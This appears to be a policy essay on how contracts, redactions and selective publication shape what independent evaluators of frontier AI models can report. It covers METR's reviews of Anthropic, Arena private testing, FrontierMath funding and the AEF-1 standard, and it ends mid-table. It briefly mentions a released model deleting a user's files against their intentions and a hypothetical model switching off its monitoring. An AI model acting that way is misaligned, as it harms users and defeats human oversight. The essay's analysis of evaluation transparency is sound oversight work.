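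The tiers are an improvement for METR, but the first tier is odd. Developers usually defend control over publication by pointing to their trade secrets, yet first-tier evaluators, who see the fewest secrets, have the least freedom to publish. Anthropic explains that trust in new evaluators takes time. A new evaluator may well misread an internal figure or fail to notice that a detail is sensitive, but fact-checking and redaction would fix those problems without a power to block the whole report.

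The first tier also gives evaluators a reason to soften their criticism. Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio wider access and publication rights after the current review. This means Anthropic approves the review and then decides whether to grant those rights. It may base that decision entirely on the quality of the work, but reviewers can't know this while deciding how bluntly to write. Anthropic could remove most of this pressure by publishing the conditions for moving up a tier.

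### METR's reports since October

METR published four reports on Anthropic and OpenAI in the three weeks after the announcement, but none provides a clear test of the third tier. One summarized the monitoring project at OpenAI, which had much weaker terms.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) also worked under older terms for their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They reviewed Anthropic's internal version of the August report and had none of the wider access that the company had just announced. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, but it redacted nothing. The reviewers made some minor changes in response to Anthropic's feedback, mostly to the wording, and changed none of their conclusions during the publication process.

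The review shows that a developer can hold a veto over a report and still leave it almost unchanged. Readers know this only because Jurkovic and colleagues were able to disclose it. A statement of what the developer changed does it no harm if it has behaved well, which is a good reason for every agreement to require one, even those that still give the developer the right to approve the report.

The other two reports appeared on 5 November and were about how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR analysed internal data over about 11 weeks, from mid-August to late October, and interviewed employees. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier.

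In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could freely publish its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR was allowed to disclose this, and the report does so near the top. It also includes a table of the important evidence that METR could and could not discuss.

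Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from this assessment, whereas it had promised only "narrowly defined" redactions for METR's embedded work. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that the assessment was separate from that programme and had begun well before it, so the company might let METR's embedded staff publish more. But these extensive redactions are the best evidence so far of what Anthropic considers too sensitive to publish.

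They did not prevent METR from disagreeing with Anthropic. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the companion to the assessment, accepts the company's view that the risk of catastrophe from its July models was low, but METR thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. A company with a right of approval could have asked METR to drop that sentence, and Anthropic was planning to go public later that month.

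### One finding under different terms

A finding from the November reports shows how much the terms matter. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that Anthropic's public report in August described a considerable speedup in its research from AI, though "not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that the overall speedup might plausibly exceed two. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the private figures, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two".

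The finding consists of the conclusion that the public report understated the acceleration, the number 1.97, and, as evidence, the internal measurement behind that number. Suppose different evaluators had found the same thing under different agreements.

Under an approval clause like the one in OpenAI's "Supplier" terms, the evaluator would have to submit her text to the developer for approval. The developer could refuse on the grounds that the number comes from a private document, and readers would see nothing. It could also offer to approve a softer version, in which AI "has made research considerably faster". That sentence is true, but readers would not learn that the evaluator had found the company describing its own estimate misleadingly.

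An evaluator in Anthropic's first tier would also need approval. Because her task is narrower, she might never see the private figure. If she did and Anthropic refused to let her publish it, it is unclear from Reuters' account whether she could announce the refusal. If Anthropic consented, she might be able to add a statement like the one by Jurkovic and colleagues, so readers would at least know that the company had a veto.

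In the second and third tiers, the evaluator's report would include the conclusion even if Anthropic objected. Anthropic might remove the 1.97 and the measurement behind it, but readers would still learn roughly that the public report understates the acceleration, that Anthropic removed the estimate showing this, and that the evaluator thinks it should have stayed. The main difference between the two tiers is that an evaluator in the third is more likely to notice such a discrepancy, because they can look through internal systems.

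| Terms | Conclusion | Number and evidence | What readers learn about anything missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval clause like OpenAI's | Appears if the developer consents | Appear if the developer consents | Nothing, unless the developer consents |
| Anthropic's first tier | Appears if Anthropic consents | Appear if Anthropic consents | Unclear from Reuters' account |
| Second and third tiers | Appears | Anthropic may redact them | That something is missing, and whether the evaluator objects |

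Even with Anthropic's broad right to redact, readers got both the conclusion and the number, so they were better informed on this point than they might have been under an approval clause.

### Is public notice of redactions enough?

Anthropic argues that notice of redactions gives readers what they most need without helping competitors. The company described its redactions to METR as removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". McCandlish gave more detail in a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). "We redacted a lot," he wrote, and he accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. But he said that details of what was driving the speedup were commercially sensitive, and that publishing them might show others how to go faster, which would increase the risks METR was worried about.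 He thought the company had made the right decision, though it was still considering the pros and cons.

The argument that a detailed report would give other developers a road map is better than the purely commercial argument for secrecy. If faster progress is dangerous, a safety report that teaches every developer how to speed up would defeat its own purpose. The argument is also very convenient for Anthropic, because it justifies withholding the information that is worth the most money. It is strong for training methods but weaker for a measurement of how fast the company is moving, because a rival could learn little from it about how to keep up.

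Notice also has a practical advantage over approval because it makes redaction embarrassing, whereas a developer with an approval clause can block a paragraph quietly. Press reports on the November assessment, for example, told general readers that Anthropic's redactions had limited what METR could say.

Critics don't think that this makes up for the missing evidence. One commenter on the copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* posted to the discussion site LessWrong criticized only OpenAI, for demanding "extremely restrictive terms" and then taking credit for an independent investigation. He wanted editorial independence and access like that of the NTSB, the American agency that investigates air crashes. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know they give something up for privileged access, even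 if nobody says so. Notice of redactions doesn't reveal what an evaluator left out because she wanted to be invited back.

The November assessment is the critics' best example. Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, regretted that Anthropic had redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, the obstacles that might slow AI research. METR had found none that would stop progress from speeding up further, one of its most alarming conclusions. An economist who expects a chip shortage to slow progress can read that METR disagrees, but she can't see enough of the evidence to decide who is right.

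METR writes that much of the evidence it saw had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to fit it together. Most of the METR staff on the project shared the estimate of a twofold speedup. Zvi gives the range as about 1.3 to 3 times. Another competent group could have reached a different number from the same documents, so the public is relying heavily on one organisation's judgement. METR acknowledges that this is far from ideal.

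METR found that it could not clearly describe some of the redactions without revealing the sensitive information. Readers who see only a vague notice of a redaction know that something is missing, but not whether it would have made them more or less worried.

Telling readers that details are missing seems enough when those details are incidental, like the full name of an agent in the Hugging Face attack. When most of the important evidence is missing, someone besides the evaluator and the developer also needs to see that evidence and tell the public whether it supports the conclusions.

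METR already does something like this for Anthropic's own reports. In March, METR (2026) reviewed the unredacted version of a risk report on Claude Opus 4.6 and included a synopsis of the redactions made for the public version. It published separate reviews of two drafts, explained how they differed, and promised another review if the public version changed in ways that affected its opinion. For its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), METR read a version with five passages that Anthropic withheld from the public, and tried to mark where its conclusions relied on non-public evidence. The finding that Anthropic's August report understated the acceleration came from the same kind of comparison.

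Nobody has yet done this for METR. A second evaluator could read the full assessment of Anthropic, look at the removed evidence and publish a page stating whether it agrees. Developers would object, with some reason, that every additional reader could leak. In August METR disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its access keys, for public models, and had later probed its systems, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive. But a second evaluator could read the material on the developer's premises and computers, as METR and Redwood did at OpenAI during the summer, and take none of it away.

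## How selective publication misleads the public

Selective publication can give readers a false picture even if every published report is accurate and complete. A second evaluator could check what a developer removed from a report, but would not notice a report that was never published.

Suppose ten evaluators each ask an unreleased chatbot 100 questions about tax. The chatbot would get 70% of such questions right in the long run, but each evaluator uses different questions, and the scores are 62, 65, 67, 68, 70, 70, 72, 73, 75 and 78. If all ten evaluators publish, readers see an average of 70. If only the three highest scores appear, readers see an average of about 75, although no evaluator has made a mistake or written anything untrue. Readers are misled equally whether the developer blocked the other seven scores or the evaluators withheld them because they wanted another invitation.

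### The best of ten tries

A developer can produce the same effect on its own by testing several versions of a model and publishing only one score. The size of the error depends on how noisy the test is, as measured by the standard deviation (σ), which is roughly the typical distance between a score and the true value. On a 100-question test where a model has a 70% chance of answering each question correctly, σ is about 4.6 percentage points.

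If the noise follows the usual bell curve, a score comes out more than 1.5σ too high about one time in 15. If a developer tests ten equally good versions, the probability that at least one gets such a score is about 50%. On average, the best of the ten scores overstates the true quality by 1.54σ. In the tax example that is 7 points, so the developer can expect to advertise 77% for a chatbot that gets 70% right.

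| Equally good versions tested | Average overstatement if only the best score appears | The same, if σ is 10 points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56σ | 6 |
| 10 | 1.54σ | 15 |
| 27 | 2.0σ | 20 |
| 50 | 2.25σ | 22 |

A longer test reduces the error, because quadrupling the number of questions halves σ. Testing the winner again on new questions and publishing only the new score removes the error, because any luck the winner had on the first questions doesn't affect its score on the new ones.

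Versions of a model usually differ in quality, so the highest scorer is probably better than average. If the real differences are as large as the noise in the scores, about half of its lead over the average is real and the rest is luck. The developer is then right to choose it, but the published score still overstates its quality.

### Private tests on Chatbot Arena

In 2025, a dispute arose over how much of a winner's lead is luck on Chatbot Arena, a website now called Arena that ranks AI models by public vote. A visitor types a request, two unnamed models answer, and the visitor picks the better answer before learning which models they were. Arena converts the votes into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method that estimates each model's strength from its results against other models. The scores work like chess ratings, where a 50-point lead means winning about 57% of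 the time.

Developers can also enter unreleased models on Arena under codenames. Anyone may vote, so this is not quite a closed test, but visitors can't choose the model or find out whose it is. Arena gives the score to the developer privately. According to Arena's *FAQ*, a score goes on the public leaderboard only if the model passes the developer's own criteria for release and meets Arena's rules. A developer can therefore test many variants and let the public see only one score.

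In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh and colleagues (2025) tried to count these variants. They collected samples of Arena's votes from January to March 2025 and asked the anonymous models who had made them. If a model's answers consistently named one company, they attributed the model to that company. They counted 10 private variants from Google and 27 from Meta, which Meta tested shortly before it released its Llama 4 models. Including Arena's separate leaderboard for questions about images, Meta's total was 43. They found none from academic laboratories.

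The count is approximate because a model can misidentify its maker. The abstract of the version accepted at the NeurIPS conference attributes the 27 variants to "one provider". The period also coincided with Meta's launch, so a different company might have had the highest count in another three-month period.

Singh and colleagues then tried the method themselves with Aya Vision, a family of models from Cohere, which competes with Meta and Google. They entered two identical copies of the smaller model without telling Arena that they were identical. One scored 1052 and the other 1069, each with a margin of error of about 20 points, and four models stood between them on the leaderboard. Two different versions of the larger model, both candidates for release, scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them. In a simulation, testing 20 variants raised the best score by about 50 points.

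Arena replied that the simulation used an arbitrary spread of scores. Arena's own simulation, based on real votes, put the gain at around 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. *Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical note from the operators, adds that the researchers had confused luck with real differences between variants. The operators argued that benchmarks are partly meant to help developers find their best variant, and that only gains from luck are a problem.

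This objection is sound. For the best of 20 scores to rise by 50 points, the scores must have a standard deviation of about 27. The margins of error in the Aya experiment suggest noise of only about 10 points. If so, roughly 7 of the 50 points would come from luck and the rest from real differences in quality. The operators were also right to criticize a larger figure of 100 points, which remains in the paper's summary of its findings although the main text gives 50.

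Arena's answer to the experiment with identical copies is weaker. The experiment showed that noise alone can separate two identical models by 17 points, which benefits a developer allowed to keep the higher score. Arena replied that the two margins of error overlap, so the scores give no evidence that the copies differ, but Singh and colleagues already knew the copies were the same. Even Arena's 11 points, which would change a model's win rate by less than two percentage points, can move the model up the ranking when rivals are this close together.

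Arena also argued that the effect of luck disappears as new votes come in. If a model starts 11 points too high after 3,000 votes, gets another 3,000 after its release, and Arena pools the old and new votes, the error falls by about half. More votes eventually correct the score, but the overstatement is largest at launch, when most people are looking.

The two sides also disagreed about whether the private tests were secret. Singh and colleagues wrote that Arena had no officially stated policy of allowing them, while Arena said it had published one in March 2024. A passage from the operators that Willison (2024) quoted on 30 April announces anonymous tests of unreleased models. But it does not mention testing several variants at once, and in its reply Arena promised to state that permission explicitly in future. A small developer could therefore have known about private tests without realising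 that it could enter 27 models. Arena says that every developer had the same right, and that it helped Cohere test nine models in early 2025, more than it helped OpenAI or xAI test. Even with equal rights, developers who can afford to build many variants benefit most.

Besides a score, a developer gets visitors' requests from each variant it tests privately, and can use them for training. When Singh and colleagues went from one variant to three, the share of Arena's requests they received rose from 5.9% to 19.4%. They found that training on Arena data made a model much better at a related automated test but helped little elsewhere. Arena replied that this test uses only 500 questions and an AI judge, so the result may not hold for human voters.

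### Arena's rules since the dispute

Singh and colleagues wanted Arena to publish the scores of all variants, including those the developer drops, and to limit how many each company may test. Arena has adopted neither proposal, but it did start a public list of models it has retired, which they had also asked for.

LMArena (2025), as the site was then called, published rules in September that label the score of any anonymously tested model "preliminary" after its release until it has received enough fresh votes. Arena had originally promised this label only for developers that tested more than ten models in parallel, but it had specified 2,000 fresh votes, whereas the published rules give no number.

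In April, Arena (2026) added stricter conditions for developers who want a public score shortly before release. The developer must confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release, and Arena removes the score if the two turn out to differ. No one can stop the test of a public model once it has begun, so a developer can't withdraw when the votes go badly. This last rule doesn't apply to anonymous tests of unreleased models.

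The written confirmation addresses a problem that arose with Llama 4. Meta had entered an experimental version of its Maverick model on the leaderboard, customised to appeal to human voters. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), the leaderboard's operators wrote that Meta should have made this clearer and that they were adding the downloadable version. The original score was accurate for the experimental version, but people could easily mistake it for the score of the version they could download.

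Arena sells evaluations to AI companies and other customers, so it has a reason to keep private testing attractive to those companies. This may be partly why the unsuccessful scores stay private.

### Early reviewers

Developers also give selected writers and programmers a new model before launch so that reviews can appear on the first day. They usually impose an embargo, which is fairly harmless by itself and stops reviewers from rushing to be first. But it means readers of the first reviews can't yet compare them with the experience of anyone the developer did not invite.

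For the launch of GPT-5 in August 2025, OpenAI invited five developers to its headquarters, including the programmer and blogger Simon Willison. Willison disclosed that he had signed an NDA and a waiver for the use of video, and that OpenAI had paid him for a couple of hours of being filmed by a professional crew as he tried the model. On launch day he called GPT-5 "my new favorite model", but added that it wasn't a dramatic departure from earlier ones. When he later reviewed a computer lent to him by Nvidia, he reported that the company had set an embargo date but hadn't asked for any say in the text, which he would have refused. Readers can't tell from disclosures like these whether a reviewer was too kind, but they can see what might have influenced him.

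According to Platformer's *GPT-5 is alive*, all the early reviewers were pleased with the model, although none quite claimed that it had transformed their work. A public backlash followed within days, and OpenAI apologised and reversed some of its decisions. The reviewers had mostly assessed whether GPT-5 was good at their tasks. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* compares the reaction to a mock funeral that fans had held for an older Claude model, so some of the anger was probably about losing familiar models. A few programmers testing the new one were unlikely to notice that problem.

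The reviews of GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026 were more mixed. Axios' *GPT-5.6 buzz builds with launch imminent* (2026) reported that many of the most enthusiastic reviews came from OpenAI employees and that independent review was limited. One outside tester called it the best model he had ever used. But the investor Matt Shumer wrote that Anthropic's Fable was "quite a bit better" on almost every task he tried, and Willison, who also had early access, did not find Sol better than Fable at complex programming.

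*Vibe Check* (Parrott, 2026) shows that a reviewer can like a product and still publish results that count against it. Parrott's colleagues at the media company Every had used Sol for about a month before the government review interrupted their access, and she wrote that they had missed it. She also reported that Sol scored 56 out of 100 on their programming test, against 90 for Fable, and came last of six models on their writing test. One colleague caught it making a serious calculation error. Parrott argued that the score of 56 understated the model's ability, but she published it, so readers can judge for themselves.

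Early access doesn't prevent all criticism. VentureBeat reported that early testers of GPT-5.2 described a big advance in reasoning and programming but only a small one in conversation. In July 2026, Willison published a fault he had found while previewing OpenAI's new voice model, which interrupted him to laugh at remarks that weren't jokes. He had first reported it privately, and OpenAI seemed to have made it less frequent.

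Some faults are missing from early reviews because they are rare. After Sol's release, Shumer reported that it had deleted almost all the files on his computer, and Zvi's *Better Call Sol The Workhorse* collected similar complaints. Zvi noted that OpenAI had warned in its own documentation that the model went beyond users' intentions and deleted things more often than GPT-5.5 did. If a fault like this affects one user in 500, about 200 of 100,000 customers will encounter it, but there is only a 4% chance that any of 20 early testers will.

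Developers also publish testers' experiences themselves. In Anthropic's *Behind the model launch*, four companies describe how they tested Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. Staff at one of them, bolt.new, avoided sharing their first impressions so as not to influence each other. This was a sensible precaution, but it can't correct for Anthropic's choice of which customers to feature. Anthropic would have been unlikely to include a company that had found the model disappointing.

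### Who paid for FrontierMath

People who write test questions can also be required to keep silent. In November 2024 the research organisation Epoch AI announced FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems for AI models. Mathematicians had written the problems in strict secrecy so that developers could not train models on them. In December OpenAI reported that its new model o3 had solved about a quarter of them, far more than earlier models had. The public learned only then that OpenAI had funded the benchmark, and in January 2025 contributors complained that they hadn't known about the funding.

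Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems, owned them, and could see both the problems and the solutions. Epoch AI could test any company's models on them and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to share the questions with anyone else. It also needed permission to reveal OpenAI's involvement. Epoch AI requested that permission before the November announcement and received it shortly before OpenAI presented o3.

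The contract therefore hid a fact about the test that changed what a score meant, though it did not suppress any score. Readers who believe that no developer has seen the problems will take a high score as evidence of mathematical skill, but if they know that one developer has the solutions, they will want to know how it used them. Epoch AI said that OpenAI had promised orally not to train on the problems. But a company can gain an advantage without training on them, for example by testing many experimental models on the problems and keeping the best one, as developers can on Arena.

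Epoch AI admitted that it had not communicated clearly enough. The contract had not prevented it from telling contributors that an AI company was paying, but it had told only some of them. It contacted contributors individually and promised to tell future ones about industry funding and access before they took part, and to tell the public about such agreements from the outset. Our World in Data, which republishes the results, now states next to them that OpenAI funded the benchmark and that its models are among those tested.

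Epoch AI was also preparing 50 problems whose solutions OpenAI would not receive. If OpenAI's models did much worse on these than on the others, that would suggest an unfair advantage. But a set of 50 can reveal only a large difference. A model that solves a quarter of such problems on average could easily score anywhere from 13% to 37% on it.

### Contracts, self-censorship and friendly testers

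The public may not learn about a model's problems because a contract forbids testers from publishing them, because testers hold back to keep their access, or because the developer chose testers who were likely to be pleased. The result may look the same to readers, but each cause leaves different evidence and is detected in different ways.

The evidence that contracts restrict testers is strong because some of the clauses are public, including the approval terms that OpenAI published in 2025 and the requirement that Epoch AI ask before naming its sponsor. Outsiders cannot count how many reports such clauses have stopped.

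A statement of what was withheld can show readers the gaps in a published report, but it can't alert them to a report that nobody published. Registering tests in advance would help expose such reports. Medical researchers publicly record what a clinical trial will measure before they know the result, so that others can notice if the result never appears. An evaluator could register that it will test a model for deception in June and expects to report by September. Developers may not want to reveal that an unreleased model exists, but a codename like METR's "playful-panda" would conceal most of what a competitor wants to know.

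Self-censorship leaves no documents, so the evidence for it comes mainly from admissions. METR, for example, has admitted that its wish for good relations with developers affected its judgement. The critical reviews of GPT-5.6 suggest that writers can resist this pressure, at least if they have their own audience. Silence that looks like self-censorship can also have other causes. Epoch AI told its contributors less than its contract with OpenAI allowed, but by its own account this was because it had been unsystematic.

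Registration makes self-censorship harder, because an evaluator who has announced a question has to explain not answering it. It does little to prevent self-censorship through tone or emphasis, which someone could detect by comparing what testers told the developer privately with what they later published. An oversight committee that already receives the private reports could do this for a sample and announce how often serious criticisms were left out of the published versions, without revealing the criticisms.

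A developer can mislead readers by choosing friendly testers, even if no contract or fear stops those testers from publishing criticism. Suppose 60% of programmers would like a new model, but the developer invites 20 who praised its previous three, and 90% of those like this one too. Readers will see about 18 favourable reviews, whereas 20 programmers chosen at random would have written about 12. Registration would not reveal the problem, because all 20 testers publish honest opinions, as they promised.

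The evidence that developers pick testers who are likely to praise their models is circumstantial. Developers choose the testers and benefit from praise, and artists who tested Sora complained that they were being used for publicity. But developers also have good reasons to invite experienced users, who are better at finding faults in AI and may also like it more than most people do.

If developers published the list of testers and the reasons for choosing them, outsiders could check over several launches whether reviewers who criticise one model rarely appear on the list for the next. Such a pattern would give other testers reason to worry about being frank. A better check would be to choose some testers at random from qualified applicants and compare their opinions with those of the testers the developer picked. Both groups would use the same version at the same time, so a large difference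 would be hard to explain except by the choice of testers.

Arena could help readers by stating next to each new score how many variants the developer had tested privately. If the number were 27, readers could allow for an overstatement of up to 2σ until fresh votes arrived. Disclosing it would reveal almost nothing about how the company builds its models.

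## Minimum publication terms in standards and law

An evaluator that negotiates alone is in a weak position because, if it refuses to let the developer approve its report, the developer can turn to a less demanding evaluator. Evaluators can avoid undercutting each other by agreeing on minimum terms before any test begins, and governments can make such terms compulsory. Evaluators, developers and governments have all published terms since 2025, but few of these documents require developers to allow any publication.

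### A standard for evaluators

The AI Evaluator Forum published AEF-1, a set of minimum conditions for independent evaluations, on 4 December 2025, according to Transluce's *Governance*. Transluce founded and chairs the Forum, a group of twelve organisations that includes SecureBio. One of the conditions is that the developer "did not exercise organizational or financial control over the evaluator". AEF-1 is about 19 pages long and includes a checklist that evaluators can complete for each evaluation.

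AEF-1 binds only the evaluators who adopt it. It can still help them negotiate, because they can tell a developer that the terms on offer would not let them complete the checklist honestly.

SecureBio has published a description of how it applies the standard. It asks for a snapshot of the model as close as possible to the version the developer will release, and another without safety filters or safety training. Its reports state which versions it had and whether its access was too limited to judge something important. It accepts money from some companies to cover its costs, discloses this, and never lets payment depend on the result.

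SecureBio shows developers its draft before publication so they can point out confidential business information, but SecureBio decides the analysis and wording. It removes protected intellectual property and dangerous biological details. A developer may not use redaction to hide a poor result, and SecureBio tells readers whether the redactions materially affect its conclusions.

SecureBio also goes beyond AEF-1. When publication is appropriate, it releases its own report alongside the developer's, as it did for GPT-5.5, so that nobody takes its findings out of context. This is a useful addition to a system card, in which the developer chooses what to quote. SecureBio also keeps some test questions private. If a model does much better on the shared questions than on the private ones, it may have learned the shared ones in training.

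An evaluator with good principles may still work under a contract that falls short of them, however. Anthropic placed SecureBio in the tier of evaluators that need Anthropic's approval to publish. Under SecureBio's principles, a developer may identify secrets but not block a report. SecureBio may not regard its current work, a review of a chapter in Anthropic's risk report, as a model assessment covered by its principles. But a reader who knew only the principles would expect SecureBio to have more freedom to publish than it does.

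### Gaps in the rules on conflicts of interest

The AEF-1 checklist includes a question on whether staff on an evaluation "simultaneously" work for the developer or a direct competitor. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, objects that someone who left the developer last month, or who has a job offer from it, can truthfully answer no. Scientific journals usually ask about the recent past as well. PNAS, for instance, counts competing interests from the previous 48 months.

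Bak-Coleman cites METR's November assessment of Anthropic as one example. One of the evaluators was discussing a job with Anthropic, yet the checklist answer on simultaneous employment was still "No". METR disclosed the talks itself, which is how Bak-Coleman learned of them. AEF-1 also has a general requirement to disclose potential conflicts. A conscientious evaluator can follow it even where the checklist has no matching question, but a less conscientious one could complete only the checklist.

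Ties to a competitor can matter too. In April 2025 Anthropic invested in Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of AI models. In November 2026 OpenAI chose Goodfire as one of its embedded assessors. If Anthropic still owns its stake, AEF-1 requires Goodfire to disclose it but still allows Goodfire to do the assessment. Zvi also relays a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. Goodfire might therefore be harsh on OpenAI to benefit its investor, or lenient in the hope of a later sale. These influences may not cancel out, and readers can weigh them only if they know about both.

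*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) extends the criticism to the whole Forum. It argues that many members depend on the same charitable donors and exchange staff with AI companies. For example, the chief executive of Guidelight used to advise OpenAI on policy and ethics.

Excluding everyone who has worked at a developer would be a mistake, because they often know best where to look for problems. An added question about the previous four years and any current job talks would take evaluators a few minutes to answer. A checklist can't remove the other pressure Bak-Coleman mentions, the wish to be invited back.

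### What evaluators ask of developers

The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) is an open letter to developers, published on 18 September 2026, six days after Sam Altman promised embedded evaluators the right to publish. It sets out what evaluators want that promise to mean. More than 200 people have signed it, including the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, but no developer has to comply.

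The signatories want embedded evaluators to have full editorial control and roughly the same access as the developer's senior risk staff. In their view, developers should not own or govern the evaluators, pay them according to their findings, or have other significant business with them. Anthropic's evaluator Faculty seems to fail the last condition because its parent company, Accenture, does so much business with Anthropic.

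The signatories accept that published reports may be redacted to protect critical interests in intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security and public safety. They also want a time limit on the redaction process, so that a developer cannot delay a report indefinitely by continuing to ask for changes. The redactions themselves need not expire.

The exception for intellectual property could be very broad. Anthropic could argue that it covers everything the company removed from METR's November assessment, and the letter contains no process for settling such a dispute.

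Another condition is protection from retaliation. The signatories ask for safeguards against lawsuits, similar to the legal safe harbour proposed for independent researchers, and for funding that continues after an unflattering report. A developer can also punish an evaluator by not inviting it back, without having to give a reason. The letter asks developers to embed several organisations and let them publish their disagreements, which would help a little because the others could still report the same problem if one critic lost its place.

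METR made its own proposal on 14 October, the day before Anthropic announced its new terms with METR. Reuters reported that METR wanted private interviews with a developer's staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access. Employees may know about undocumented problems and are more likely to mention them if their manager is not in the room.

Publication terms also need to cover interviews, as they do in OpenAI's November agreement with Apollo. Under the terms Zvi quotes, Apollo cannot publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits its conclusions.

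Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a monitoring system was off for two weekends. Apollo can look for the gap in the system's records and publish what it finds. If it can't get the records, it has to ask OpenAI. This requirement protects OpenAI from an employee's mistake or exaggeration, but the request may reveal who talked to Apollo. An employee who realises this may decide not to mention the weekends.

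### What developers have offered

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, asked less of its members in an earlier document from August 2025. It described outside assessments as a way to confirm a developer's claims, make its methods more robust, or supply expertise it lacks. It recommended them "where appropriate", which lets each developer decide whether it needs one. All three purposes help the developer make better judgements, and an assessor can serve them without telling the public anything.

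The principles OpenAI announced in September 2026 are closer to the evaluators' letter. They give assessors control over their findings and, according to Reuters, call for developers and assessors to disclose methods and conflicts of interest.

The main difference is that the letter specifies the level of access, that of senior employees who do similar work, while OpenAI leaves it to negotiation. A developer can therefore let an evaluator publish freely and still avoid embarrassment by agreeing only to a narrow test. OpenAI acknowledged that its November agreement with METR was narrower than the broad survey of misbehaviour METR had proposed. Zvi noted that none of the four assessments OpenAI agreed to that month would check whether it follows its own safety commitments.

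Mikita Balesni, one of the safety researchers OpenAI dismissed in 2026, watched some of these negotiations before he left. Altman had already promised access like an employee's, so Balesni asked his colleagues, "Why are we having these conversations at all?" A company still has to settle details such as customer data and computer security, but it need not renegotiate the basic promise with each evaluator.

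The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is even vaguer. President Trump signed the one-page document on 29 September with executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceXAI. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), the companies pledged to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" to assess their safety practices. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it gives no rules for conducting the reviews, so a company could honour it by hiring an auditor and keeping the report secret.

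OpenAI has presented its November agreements as fulfilling the accord. They probably do, which mainly shows how little it requires.

### What governments require

The *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (July 2026) advises evaluators on the automated testing of language models. Its publisher, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, is a network of AI institutes through which ten governments and government bodies work together, including the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union. The document can help an evaluator decide what a good report should contain, but it is only guidance and does not override a contract that keeps the same information confidential.

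The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice goes further. Signing is voluntary, but developers that sign can use the Code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. With some exceptions, the Code provides for independent external evaluation of the models that pose the most serious risks. Signatories send the EU's AI Office a report on each such model and attach any available reports by outside evaluators, as far as confidentiality obligations allow.

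Under the Code, an authority can receive an evaluator's report through the developer. Evaluators are meant to keep control over publishing their findings, but the Code does not override the contracts they have signed, even if a clause makes every result from an unreleased model confidential.

The Code also calls for "appropriate" access without specifying what this means in practice, as *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* points out. The paper proposes three levels of access. At AL1, the lowest, evaluators can query the model and read its answers but receive little other information. AL2 gives them partial access to the model's workings and substantial information about it. At AL3, they can examine the model fully and receive comprehensive information.

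A contract that specified AL2 would be much easier to enforce than one that promised "appropriate access", and readers of the report would know how much access the evaluators had. The level does not determine what evaluators may publish, though. An evaluator with AL3 learns more secrets than one with AL1, so without separate publication terms, better access could lead to a report with more omissions.

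American states have so far concentrated on what developers must disclose. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a report on each new frontier model, including how far outside evaluators were involved. Developers may redact trade secrets and security details, but they must describe and justify the redactions as far as the redactions' purpose allows, and keep the unredacted information for five years.

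SB 53's redaction rule is better than what most evaluators have in their contracts, but it applies only to the developer's own documents. The law neither gives outside testers a right to publish nor requires them to report to an authority. Its whistleblower protections cover certain employees of the developer, so a red teamer in Nathan Labenz's position could not rely on them.

Lawmakers have since become more worried. In September 2026, *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026) described that summer's incidents with AI agents as a "warning shot". Illinois's SB 315 provides for annual outside audits from 2028. How much the public learns from an audit depends on who receives the auditor's report and how much of it they may pass on.

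Two California bills, as introduced in 2025, differed on who would receive reports from AI certifiers and auditors. Under SB 813, the attorney general would designate private organisations to certify AI models, and certification would help a developer defend itself in court if a model caused harm. These organisations would report to the attorney general and the legislature every year. AB 1405 would require certain AI auditors to register with the state and give their reports to the companies they audited. Neither bill focused on a tester's right to publish.

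Under SB 813's approach, if several organisations can issue a certificate that is valuable in court, developers will also be tempted to choose the most lenient organisation unless the state checks the certifiers' work.

### Dana's finding under these terms

The table compares these documents using the case of Dana, the hypothetical evaluator who found that an unreleased model switched off its monitoring in 4% of long tasks. The developer shelved the model and refused to let her publish. For each document, the table assumes that her contract had followed its terms.

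| Terms | Would the public learn of the 4%? | Would anyone else? |
|---|---|---|
| AEF-1, as SecureBio applies it | Yes, without confidential technical details | The developer sees the draft first |
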